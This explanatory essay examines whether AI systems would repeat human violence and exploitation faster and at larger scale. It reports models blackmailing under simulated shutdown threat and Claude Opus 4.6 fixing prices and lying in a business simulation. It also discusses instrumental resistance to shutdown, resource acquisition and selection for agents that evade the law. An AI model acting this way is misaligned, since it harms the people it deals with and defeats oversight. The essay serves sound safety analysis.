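# Would AI Systems Repeat Human Violence and Exploitation Faster, at Larger Scale and Without Foresight?

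## The claim and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude learn much of what they know from text that people wrote, which records cooperation, trade and kindness as well as war, fraud, slavery and blackmail. Some researchers argue that AI systems will therefore repeat the destructive side of human conduct, and that the speed and scale at which they could do so are more dangerous than any malice of their own. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) present the modern version of this argument in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*. A related claim is that such systems would lack the foresight that sometimes restrains people.

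The argument contains three propositions:

1. AI systems would reproduce human patterns of harm, such as coercion, deceit and exploitation.
2. They would do so much faster than people do, and at much larger scale.
3. They would lack the foresight that restrains people at least some of the time.

None of these propositions implies another, so each needs its own evidence. A system could learn bullying from human text and still bully no faster than a person. A trading program can act within milliseconds without having learned anything from human cruelty. A system with excellent foresight could do great harm on purpose.

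### From human text to an AI agent

These systems are built on large language models, programs that learn to predict how a piece of text continues. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the model an immense collection of documents, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections wherever its predictions go wrong. The result is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a short story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference to protect his own chances. To continue such a story well, a model needs more than grammar. It must also keep some track of what each character wants, knows and hides. It must do the same for the people involved in a blackmail letter or an unequal treaty, so it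 learns patterns of harm along with everything else that helps it predict people.

Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they do not. Marks and colleagues argue that a base model can simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant" that users talk to. They are unsure how complete this account is.

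Sornette and colleagues argue that post-training makes a model less ready to use coercion but leaves its knowledge of coercion in place. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a relevant experiment on OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). At several points during pre-training, the researchers had the model write about a cruel character and then about a harmless one, averaged its internal activity in each case, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction inside the model that corresponds to the trait they call "evil", and adding it back while the model writes makes the output more cruel. They could already find this direction after 0.22% of pre-training, and directions from early pre-training still worked on the finished, post-trained model.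 One step of post-training, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, weakened the effect without eliminating it, and they conclude that post-training "only tunes its volume".

The researchers deliberately pushed the model towards cruelty, so they showed that the trait can still be brought out after post-training, but they did not measure how often the model would become cruel without that push. They also studied only four traits, in two small models.

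Other experiments suggest that developers can change what a model inherits. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the discussion of AI in models' pre-training text. Removing that discussion lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what developers intend. Adding invented examples of well-behaved AI systems, at about 1% of the text, lowered it much further. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that when models were fine-tuned after pre-training only on third-person stories about human characters, the Assistant could take on those characters' traits. How strongly a model reproduces human harm thus depends on its pre-training text and its later training, which can increase or reduce it.

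A model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a code runner. Developers build one by adding software, called scaffolding, that lets a model plan, keep notes and operate those tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, includes a system only if it can do most tasks independently, choose its own tools and change things on a computer as well as read them.

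Agency comes in degrees. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four features that increase it: how much the system works out for itself how to reach a goal, how directly it affects the world without a person in between, how far it behaves as if it had a measurable objective, and how far ahead it plans or predicts. A search engine leaves the user to pick and read the papers for a literature review, while a more agentic system produces the review from the topic alone. Chan and colleagues add that greater agency does not shift responsibility from people to the machine.

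### Speed, scale, values and foresight

Speed here means the number of actions one copy of a system takes per unit of time. Scale means how many copies act at once and how many people they reach. The two often rise together, but not always, since even a slow copy may post to millions of people. Amplification is an increase in the speed or scale of a harm that people already commit. Friction is the delay, cost or need for other people's cooperation that slows a harmful act or limits its spread.

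A system's "values" are what it is disposed to pursue or avoid, whether or not anything inside it resembles wanting. They show in how often it chooses a harmful action, which depends on the situation. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots. A harm rate measured in a chatbot may therefore be too low for an agent.

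In ordinary speech, foresight combines three abilities: predicting what an action will lead to later, giving that consequence weight, and acting accordingly. Marks and colleagues describe agency in nearly the same terms, as preferences about future states, reasoning about consequences, and behaviour that brings the preferred states about. Each of the three abilities can fail on its own. A driver who has never met ice does not predict the skid. A factory owner may know exactly what his waste does to the river and not care. People who both know and care still fail to act accordingly, because stress, fear and time pressure routinely defeat human self-control, as Sornette and colleagues point out.

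With machines too, evidence that a system predicts well does not show whether it will hold back from causing harm. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, was told to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. Price-fixing requires some understanding of how rivals will respond, so a failure to predict is an unlikely explanation. More probably, the model gave little weight to the harm to everyone else compared with the profit.

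### A formula for expected harm

A simple piece of accounting ties these terms together:

expected harm = copies × actions per copy per hour × hours until stopped × share of actions that are harmful × damage per harmful action

Scale covers the number of copies and the number of people a single action reaches, which is part of the damage per harmful action. Speed is the number of actions per hour. Hours until stopped are the time to intervention, measured from the start of a harmful process until someone stops it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says agents carry more risk partly because they act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm. The share of harmful actions reflects both values and foresight, since an agent that foresees a bad outcome and gives it weight will choose the action that leads to it less often.

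In an example with invented figures, one person takes 20 actions an hour for 8 hours, and 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. The comparison is with 1,000 copies of an AI agent, each working 50 times as fast with the same share of harmful actions. Each harmful action counts as one unit of damage.

| | One person | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per copy per hour | 20 | 1,000 |
| Hours until stopped | 8 | 8 |
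| Total actions | 160 | 8,000,000 |
| Harmful share | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected harmful acts | 0.16 | 8,000 |

The person commits no harmful acts on about 85 days in 100, while the copies together commit one every 3.6 seconds on average. An action by a copy is exactly as likely to be harmful as an action by the person. The copies commit 50,000 times as many harmful acts only because there are 1,000 of them, each acting 50 times as fast as the person. If the harmful share of their actions were 50,000 times smaller, they would commit harmful acts at the same rate as the person.

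The multiplication assumes that the factors are independent and that every harmful act does the same damage. Neither assumption holds in general. For example, speed can change how long it takes people to intervene. A thousand frauds in an hour may trigger an alarm that one fraud a week would not, or they may be over before anyone looks.

The damage each act does can also change as harm accumulates. Thieves who return to an account they have already emptied do no further damage, while in a cascade the damage grows because each failure sets off others. Sornette and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when high-frequency trading programs, interacting within milliseconds, triggered extreme price swings and a brief collapse in liquidity (the ease with which traders can find a buyer or seller). The total damage from such an episode can't be calculated by multiplying the number of trades by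 a fixed amount of damage per trade.

Copies of one model share its flaws, so they can all make the same mistake at once, which a thousand people seldom do. If the copies in the example err independently, nearly every day brings about 8,000 harmful acts, give or take a couple of hundred. Now suppose that one day in 1,000 brings a situation that triggers the same flaw in every copy at every step, and that all other days pass without harm. The average is still 8,000 a day, but it comes from 999 days with no harmful acts and one day with 8 million. A safety team that planned for 8,000 a day would be unprepared for that one day.

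### Wiener's article of 1960

The worry about speed is much older than language models. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines may act too quickly for people to correct them. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He was disputing the popular assumption that people can correct a machine whenever they like because nothing comes out of it except what they put in. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but a machine may finish its task long before anyone grasps how it works, and by then criticism is useless. The "very slowness of our human actions" may nullify our control, he wrote, just as a driver may hit a wall before he can react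 to seeing it. He pointed to checkers programs that adjusted their own strategy from past games and were already beating the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play.

Stopping a machine takes information as well as a switch. Wiener compared the human operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand because he does not sense his body's position. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener also described a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory can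 cause this loss without operating in milliseconds, as long as it outpaces the information reaching its owner. The hours before someone stops it add up because nobody knows that it needs to be stopped.

The stated purpose is also a problem in these stories, since the broom and the factory both do what they are instructed to do. Wiener's most serious example was a machine that learns from war games how to conduct a "push-button war". If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points by sacrificing the country's survival. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine too fast and irrevocable to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This connects the worry about purpose to the worry about speed, since a badly stated purpose does little harm if people can stop the machine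 in time to correct it.

The article discusses human foresight. Wiener wanted the people in charge to foresee unwanted consequences while they could still step in. The modern claim adds the question of whether the machine itself could foresee them.

Arthur Samuel, the computer scientist who had written IBM's checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*), arguing that any intentions a machine seems to show are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. This fits today's models badly, since they learn from data and nobody writes out the rules by which they act. A later complaint of his holds up better. Samuel (1981) accused those who shared Wiener's view of "flaying the computer for man's failings". He preferred a calmer paper that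 Wiener had written in the early 1950s, which traced the danger of machines to "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than to any will of their own. On that point, Wiener's earlier view is close to that of researchers who now describe AI as an amplifier of human conduct.

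## The view that AI repeats human harm at greater speed

In 2025 Anthropic reported that many leading language models turned to blackmail or corporate espionage in simulated scenarios that threatened them with shutdown or set their goals in conflict, even in cases where they had acknowledged the ethical rules against it. Sornette and colleagues think this should not have surprised the many readers who took it as a sign that something had gone wrong inside the models. In their account, people who hold damaging information and have few other options often use it, and a model that learned from human text has learned this too.

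Their argument has five steps:

1. Language models learn the full range of human dealings from text, coercion and exploitation included.
2. Post-training changes how readily a model produces each pattern but removes none of them.
3. Scarcity, threats and unequal power bring out the coercive patterns, as they do among people.
4. Human societies have survived their own conflicts partly because information moved slowly and institutions were cumbersome, so damage tended to stay local and people had time to adjust.
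5. AI removes much of that delay, and conflicts that once took decades to unfold may come to a head before institutions can adapt.

The argument does not require a machine to be conscious or to want anything that people don't. Its claims about learning and coercion apply to existing models, while its claims about delay mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. The claims about delay therefore rely more on history and forecasting than on experiments.

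### Fiske's four relational models

Sornette and colleagues use relational models theory, which the anthropologist Alan Fiske set out in 1991, to describe what AI models learn. Fiske holds that people everywhere deal with one another in four basic ways.

| Relational model | How people deal with each other | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | They treat the group as one and keep no accounts | A family eating from one pot |
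| Authority ranking | Subordinates defer, and superiors owe them guidance and protection | A ship's captain and crew |
| Equality matching | They keep things even, through turns, equal shares or retaliation in kind | Neighbours taking turns to drive to work |
| Market pricing | They go by ratios such as prices, wages or costs against benefits | Renting a flat |

The same people can use several of these forms at once. Two sisters who run a café may share meals without keeping count, split the weekend shifts evenly and pay their staff by the hour. None of the four forms is good or bad in itself. According to Sornette and colleagues, the four also emerge from a mathematical model that Sornette published with Maxime Favre in 2015, as patterns that repeated dealings between two parties tend to settle into. This evidence is about people and does not show that a language model sorts human dealings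 in the same way.

Sornette and colleagues describe blackmail as a hybrid of authority ranking and market pricing. A man who demands £5,000 to keep quiet about a colleague's affair imposes terms like a superior and names a price like a seller. The arrangement seldom lasts, because authority usually depends on a durable relationship that both sides accept, which a blackmailer and his victim lack. They place blackmail at the far end of a continuum that includes ultimatums, debt traps, unequal treaties and a monopoly's take-it-or-leave-it contracts. They also call recent American tariff negotiations with allies indistinguishable from blackmail in game-theoretic terms, since the allies accepted one cost under threat of a greater one.

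The continuum is less smooth than this suggests. A customer who rejects a monopolist's contract goes without the goods but is no worse off than before the offer, whereas a blackmail victim who refuses to pay is worse off than if the blackmailer had never approached her. By this test, tariff threats do resemble blackmail, but ordinary hard bargains do not. Authority ranking, as Sornette and colleagues define it, also includes a duty of care that no blackmailer accepts.

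Human texts describe blackmail as a crime that frightens its victims and can lead to prison, so a model that learns from them how blackmail works also learns that most people condemn it. Developers can build on that knowledge in post-training.

### From knowing a strategy to using it

Sornette and colleagues accept that a model can represent a strategy without using it everywhere, just as a bank's fraud staff can know how fraud works without committing it. They also grant that the training texts are full of everyday cooperation, politeness and self-sacrifice, and that models are therefore helpful by default. Post-training strengthens that tendency. But they argue that in unfamiliar or hostile situations with high stakes and few ways out, strategies that have worked for people under similar pressure may come to dominate.

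Rare situations could account for most of the harm, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a model coerces someone in 1 of every million ordinary situations but in 1 of every 10 situations of extreme pressure, and that 100 situations in a million are extreme. Over a million situations, the model would coerce people about 11 times, and 10 of those cases would come from the 100 extreme situations. A safety test that used only ordinary situations would find about one case in a million and miss most of the danger. But training that halved the rate under extreme pressure would prevent 5 of the 11 cases, so the model's dispositions still matter a great deal even if Sornette and colleagues are right about what triggers coercion.

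People under pressure sometimes help each other rather than coerce each other. They have shared food under wartime rationing and dug strangers out of collapsed buildings. Sornette and colleagues associate sharing with stable, low-threat conditions, but people have also written many accounts of sharing in terrible conditions. What a model learns about scarcity from those accounts is an empirical question, which researchers have begun to study in simulated societies of AI agents.

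The OLMo-3 study gives some support to the claim that post-training removes nothing, but complete removal is a very demanding standard. Expected harm depends on how often a model uses a strategy, and the experiments on pre-training text suggest that developers can change that considerably. Sornette and colleagues accept that safety training is essential for reducing risk in many settings, but they deny that it can be complete because they expect it to fail under pressure. They add that banning an effective strategy may make a model's training conflict with what it has learned and so produce new, unintended behaviour, but they give no measurements of this effect.

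Proponents of this view also argue that greater speed and scale themselves weaken inhibition, as they do in people. This is doubtful for software. A person in a hurry has less time to think, but the same model on a chip twice as fast does the same computation in half the time. The share of its actions that are harmful stays the same unless someone also shortens its deliberation or removes a human check. Adding copies doesn't change how each copy behaves either, although more copies will together encounter more of the rare situations in which the model behaves badly.

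### Whether moral disagreement makes dispositions unimportant

Sornette and colleagues have another reason to doubt that training can solve the problem. People disagree about what is moral, and their views change with their circumstances. Some societies under chronic scarcity abandoned their old people so that others could live, and regarded this as virtuous. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people in liberal democracies who had treated privacy as almost inviolable came to see refusing to share health data as irresponsible. A developer who wants a "moral" model must therefore choose between moralities, such as a utilitarian and a Confucian one, and any choice would build the views of one time and place into the model as if they were universal. They argue that training only on wholesome texts would not help, since it would leave the model unprepared for the situations in which judgement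 matters most.

They support this with a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The difficulty behind it is easy to see with three neighbours who must decide what to do with an empty plot:

- Ann prefers a garden to a car park, and a car park to a playground.
- Ben prefers a car park to a playground, and a playground to a garden.
- Cleo prefers a playground to a garden, and a garden to a car park.

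Suppose three people are choosing between a garden, a car park and a playground, and by two votes to one they prefer the garden to the car park, the car park to the playground, and the playground to the garden. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so there is no best choice. Arrow proved that this problem is not limited to majority voting. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options only by how people rank those two, and preventing any one person from dictating the result. Sornette and colleagues conclude that there is no coherent "best interest of humanity" for an AI system to serve.

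However, Arrow's theorem leaves room for shared interests. Respect for unanimous preferences is one of its conditions, so if all three neighbours would prefer any of these uses to a toxic dump, an acceptable method must rank the dump last. Sornette and colleagues themselves say that morality everywhere has a minimal anchor in avoiding suffering, and that people share the aim that humanity should survive. They regard survival as a limit on what may happen, which does not help with trade-offs. But a limit is enough to distinguish a system that often extorts money from one that almost never does, and people who disagree about euthanasia or taxation can still agree on which of the two they would rather have running their bank.

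In their recommendations, they reply that even a technically aligned system can do harm if its owner deploys it in a market that rewards exploitation or puts speed before safety. They would regulate who controls AI systems, at what scale and with what incentives. This is a good argument that well-behaved models are not enough for safety, but it does not show that a model's behaviour makes no difference. They also recommend that developers measure how each model performs in the four relational modes and disclose any human behaviour they have deliberately suppressed, and there would be little point in doing this if models' dispositions did not matter.

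Barath Raghavan and the security technologist Bruce Schneier also worry about harm without malice, and they want to measure AI agents' dispositions directly. Arthur Samuel had told Wiener that a machine is not a genie, but in an essay in Schneier on Security's *July 2026 Archives* (2026), Raghavan and Schneier argue that people have now built genies. They propose a "Genie coefficient" for the gap between what a user asks of an agent and what the agent does. An agent asked to buy a concert ticket, for example, might rent servers and pose as millions of buyers, crowding out everyone else. To find such behaviour, they would place agents in an isolated copy of a real system, leave tempting shortcuts open, vary how much freedom the surrounding software allows, and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. Two equally fast agents could do very different amounts of damage in such a test.

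### What delay has protected

Sornette and colleagues argue that human societies have grown richer and healthier despite disagreeing about almost everything because the consequences of bad decisions arrived slowly and the economy, politics and social life were only loosely connected. A failure in one of these areas often did not spread to the others. They expect AGI to speed up decisions and connect these areas more tightly, which would turn old contradictions, such as the one between economic growth and environmental limits, into acute crises.

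Friction can also come from needing one more person's agreement. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) describe an incident from the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. American warships were dropping depth charges near a Soviet submarine that had lost radio contact, and its crew did not know whether war had begun. Firing its nuclear torpedo required the consent of the captain and the political officer, and both gave it. Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla, happened to be aboard and persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the crew of any other submarine in the area would have launched. The episode supports the value of friction, but it also shows how much societies have relied on luck to survive.

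Only some of the historical cases that Sornette and colleagues offer concern speed. These are the Flash Crash of 2010 and the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when an automated system wrongly warned of an American missile attack. But the financial crisis of 2007–08 took more than a year to unfold, and the supply-chain failures of the pandemic lasted for months. Those disasters spread because banks and factories depended heavily on each other. They are evidence that tight connections are dangerous, and such connections could make AI systems dangerous even if they acted no faster than people.

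Sornette and colleagues acknowledge that greater power need not destabilise a society. If many rivals gain the same tool, none may be able to dominate the rest. They think this balance holds only where the contest is simple and its terms are fixed. In real economies and international politics, new technology keeps making new kinds of action possible, and a few actors tend to exploit them first.

As a remedy, they recommend compulsory delays and several rounds of approval for large or irreversible decisions, limits on the speed and scale of deployment, and barriers that stop a failure in automated finance from spreading to government. Finance, aviation and nuclear command already operate under such constraints despite intense competition. But if institutions can keep these delays, people, rather than AI alone, are responsible for removing them, usually because they expect to gain something.

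### Competition as a source of selfish agents

Hendrycks and colleagues, writing for the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argue that competition will favour AI agents that get results with fewer restraints, whatever anyone intends. They draw on the biologist Richard Lewontin, who held that natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. AI development appears to meet all three conditions. Companies build many different systems, base the next generation on the successful ones, and copy their rivals. Systems that save more labour or are harder to switch off may then spread further.

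One example compares an agent under the rule "never break the law" with an agent under the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second rule allows more options, so the agent that follows it may win more business wherever detection is unlikely or fines are small, even if nobody built it to commit crimes.

The speed of this process depends on how quickly one generation replaces another. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of agents follow the looser rule and that they spread 10% faster per generation than the law-abiding ones. Their numbers relative to the law-abiding agents after *t* generations are

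(1 ÷ 99) × 1.1^*t*

and they become the majority after 49 generations. If a generation lasts a year, regulators have about half a century to notice. If it lasts a week, they have less than a year.

The argument is vulnerable because selection can also favour restraint. If inspections and fines made these agents spread 10% more slowly, the 1.1 in the same sum would become 0.9 and they would dwindle. Breeders have selected animals for tameness for thousands of years, and AI developers could select for restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that companies are also under selection, because if restraint costs money, a less careful rival will do without it. They point to OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 when it needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals. They also recommend safety regulation that gives careful companies the advantage,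 so they don't regard the outcome as settled. The outcome depends on how large an advantage unrestrained agents have, which they do not estimate.

Their definition of "selfish" is also so broad that it covers any trait that expands the influence of AI systems at people's expense, including automating a job and leaving its holder unemployed. Many ordinary machines would count as selfish by that standard. Evidence that automation spreads is therefore weak evidence that deceit by AI systems will spread.

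Selection differs from the mechanism in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* because it could produce ruthless agents even if their training texts contained no cruelty. Selection also acts on how agents behave, so dispositions matter more in this explanation than in Sornette and colleagues' account.

Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could come to think so much faster than people that the gap would resemble the one between people and plants. They imagine a new human species that thinks and acts 30% faster every year. Its members would be about 14 times as fast after 10 years and about 190 times as fast after 20. At 300 times human speed, a machine could do 50 hours of human thinking while it waited ten minutes for a person's answer. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that once AI systems deal mostly with each other, consulting people would only slow them down, and people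 would have little to offer in return.

However, waiting is a disadvantage mainly when a rival does not wait, so this argument too depends on competition. It also assumes that agents cooperate only when they gain something in return. Developers may be able to train agents to defer to people even when the agents gain nothing from it, provided that selection does not later undo the training.

Their story of an automated war combines the two arguments. Military leaders would prefer every country to automate less, but because they distrust each other, they give machines more and more control over the decision to retaliate. One day a system falsely detects an attack and strikes back at once. The other side's systems retaliate, and the war is over before anyone has worked out how it began. The story is fiction and illustrates a mechanism without showing how likely it is. Both the readiness to retaliate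 and the distrust that led each side to automate are human.

### Schneier's four changes

Schneier, who teaches public policy at Harvard, first made a related argument about weapons. AIwire (2017) quoted him as saying that the issue with autonomous weapons was "how quickly can you turn a weapon off" when it misbehaves, and that it matters greatly whether the answer is a second, an hour or never. In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, Schneier (2021) wrote that hacking is as old as humanity and that AI systems will take it up. He uses the term broadly to mean exploiting loopholes for influence, power or wealth. In the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), he predicted that AI systems would exploit weaknesses in social, economic and political systems at a speed, scale and scope that amount to a difference in kind.

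He later added sophistication to the list. With the data scientist Nathan Sanders, in Schneier on Security's *Where AI Provides Value*, an essay from June 2025, he explains the four advantages that AI can have over people:

- **Speed:** AI sharpens blurred images fast enough to process video, which people could never do by hand.
- **Scale:** Advertising systems judge which advertisement to show in millions of places at once, where a human marketer would work on one.
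- **Scope:** A chatbot writes essays, poems and computer code in more languages and styles than any one person can.
- **Sophistication:** AI weighs more factors together than a person can, as AlphaFold2 does when it predicts the shapes of proteins.

An AI system that is only adequate at a task may still do more harm than a person if it is very fast or widely used.

Schneier argues that when one of these advantages grows large enough, the activity itself changes. High-frequency trading, for example, allows strategies and carries risks that human trading does not. Schneier on Security's *How AI Will Change Democracy* (2024) gives a clearer example from the law. Suing someone is expensive, so a lawsuit signals that the plaintiff is serious. If AI makes suing almost free, a lawsuit no longer signals this, and the courts may be overwhelmed.

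A difference of degree can become a difference in kind when load exceeds capacity. Suppose a court can decide 1,000 cases a month. It keeps up with 900 new cases a month, but with 1,100 it falls behind by 100 every month, and the backlog grows for as long as filings continue at that rate. The number of new cases has risen by less than a quarter and the plaintiffs are no more malicious than before, but the court can no longer catch up. Anyone who claims that speed or scale has changed a harm in kind should therefore be able to name the limit that it has crossed.

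In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security in October 2025, Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron write that AI systems can find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders can no longer rely on their long-standing assumption that they will have time to repair a flaw after it becomes known. They also describe how the same abilities could help defenders, and could even lead to networks that find and repair their own flaws. They call their forecasts speculation.

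The four changes can therefore help people as well as harm them. In the 2024 talk Schneier also describes cheap legal help for people who cannot afford a lawyer, and software that guides people through benefit claims. He thinks the deciding factor is that AI magnifies its users' power unequally, and he has kept to this theme since. Schneier (2026), in *Essays*, describes current models as in effect "a universal adviser to help people do harmful things", and an essay he wrote with Seva Gunitsky that October is about how AI both empowers and endangers dictators. In these cases a person has the destructive purpose, and the AI system extends that person's reach. The cases support the idea that AI amplifies human harm, but they provide little evidence about whether a model would turn to coercion without being asked.

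AI systems could cause some harms quickly without anyone intending destruction. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, which Schneier on Security republished from another writer, imagines a disaster in July 2028. After a bug at a major internet provider, companies' AI agents rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other providers mistake the rush for an attack and lock customers out. Firms switch to their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and the power companies' agents impose blackouts. Driverless cars stop in the road and block ambulances, while investors' agents trade on the panic. Each agent does its job, so judging their actions one by one would reveal little wrong. Such a disaster would support fears about the speed and tight connections of AI systems, but it would not be an example of AI repeating human violence or exploitation.

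## The view that AI goals are the main danger

Some researchers hold that the danger of an AI system lies in its goal, because speed and scale only multiply whatever the system is trying to do. The speed that lets a trading program lose a fortune in a morning would also let a medical program check a hospital's whole archive of scans for missed tumours. If an agent takes 160 actions a day and the average action does one unit of good, making it 50 times as fast raises the daily gain from 160 units to 8,000. If the average action does one unit of damage, the daily loss grows by the same factor. Speed can't turn a gain into a loss unless it also changes the value of an average action, as it would if cheap lawsuits overwhelmed a court.

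### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument against the common hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself that it shouldn't harm anyone. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as steps towards something else. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, a brilliant agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

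Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. This includes the predictive part of foresight but not how much an agent cares about what it predicts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain except on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Whether or not this is irrational, he could still be intelligent and plan well, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays. Bostrom adds that even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could plan superbly and still lack the abilities needed to grasp them.

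He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system has no room for complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. A more important limit is that the thesis only covers which agents are possible, not how likely any particular goal is. Someone who expects AI systems to copy human vices can therefore accept all of it.

### How a harmless goal can lead to harm

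Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is a prediction that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same instrumental ones, because these help achieve almost any final goal. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent can't finish its work if someone switches it off, and it will stop working towards its present goal if someone replaces that goal. It doesn't need to fear death to avoid being switched off. Bostrom compares this to filing a tax return, which people do without any inner drive to.

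His most modest example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Even after making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly and that every clip meets the specification, so it has a reason to check. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a mistake starts at 1% and that each check, with any repairs, cuts the remaining chance by 90%. The chance would then be 0.1% after one check and 0.01% after two.

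| Checks completed | Remaining chance of a mistake | Gain from the latest check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.09 percentage points |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.009 percentage points |

The gains from checking shrink quickly but never reach zero. If checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it will keep checking forever and acquire more instruments and computers to do so. Anyone who wants those computers back is then an obstacle to it, even though nobody built it to dislike people.

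The problem disappears if the agent in the example counts each check as a loss equivalent to 0.1 percentage points, because it would then check once and stop. Bostrom accepts that his conclusion requires resources to be easy to acquire, and that it is less certain for agents facing rivals of similar power. It applies best to a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any person) that has no serious opposition. An AI agent working for a company within a fixed budget is in a very different situation.

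### Goals that nobody chose

Bostrom left open which goals AI systems would have. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave an answer in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*).

Chapter 4 of the book is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", according to its online *Resources for Chapter 4*. Developers reward a model's behaviour, but they do not choose the internal mechanisms that produce it. An earlier essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people did not come to want whatever food best served that end. They developed complicated tastes, such as preferring ice cream frozen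 to melted. Similarly, a model rewarded whenever users say they are satisfied might come to pursue those statements rather than users' satisfaction. The two would go together in training, but could separate once the system had other ways to get people to say they were satisfied.

Such a goal need not resemble any human motive. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human curiosity depends on many specific mechanisms in the brain, and that an intelligent machine without curiosity need not add it. A machine can gather information because it is useful. By the same reasoning, a machine could destroy a city without hatred if it had a use for the land.

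*If AIs are trained on human data ...*, a page of the book's online supplement, responds to the objection that models learn from human text by arguing that this helps, but not much. It offers a comparison with monkeys at typewriters, which are vastly more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare but will still never do it. It also argues that a model may know exactly what people mean by "kindness" and be motivated by something else. However, monkeys type at random, whereas training on human text pushes a model towards human patterns at every step. The comparison does not settle how much this training shapes a model's motives, which is the point in dispute.

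Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that a system with mostly human values would be mostly safe. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the love of novelty, and so gives everyone the same "best" day over and over. They don't expect this, and use it only to show how much one missing value could matter. A system that wanted people to be free and get what they want might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction.

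The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts much of this but rejects the conclusion. Slightly wrong goals would be disastrous in a machine that people allowed to reshape the world without correction, but he thinks nobody should be trying to build one. He thinks developers should instead aim for systems that follow instructions safely and refuse to do certain things, such as resist shutdown. Such systems may refuse reliably enough even if their motivations are somewhat unlike a person's. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, such as labeling a doctored picture of a gorilla as a school bus, yet they work well enough for ordinary use.

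Carlsmith's argument shows that strange motives alone do not prove doom, because they must also lead to catastrophic actions in situations that a system actually encounters. But it does not show that the refusals will hold, and he acknowledges that an agent with a long-term goal may look for a route just outside whatever its training forbids. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to depend on machines that are both alien and smarter than people.

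### Copied vices and unchosen goals

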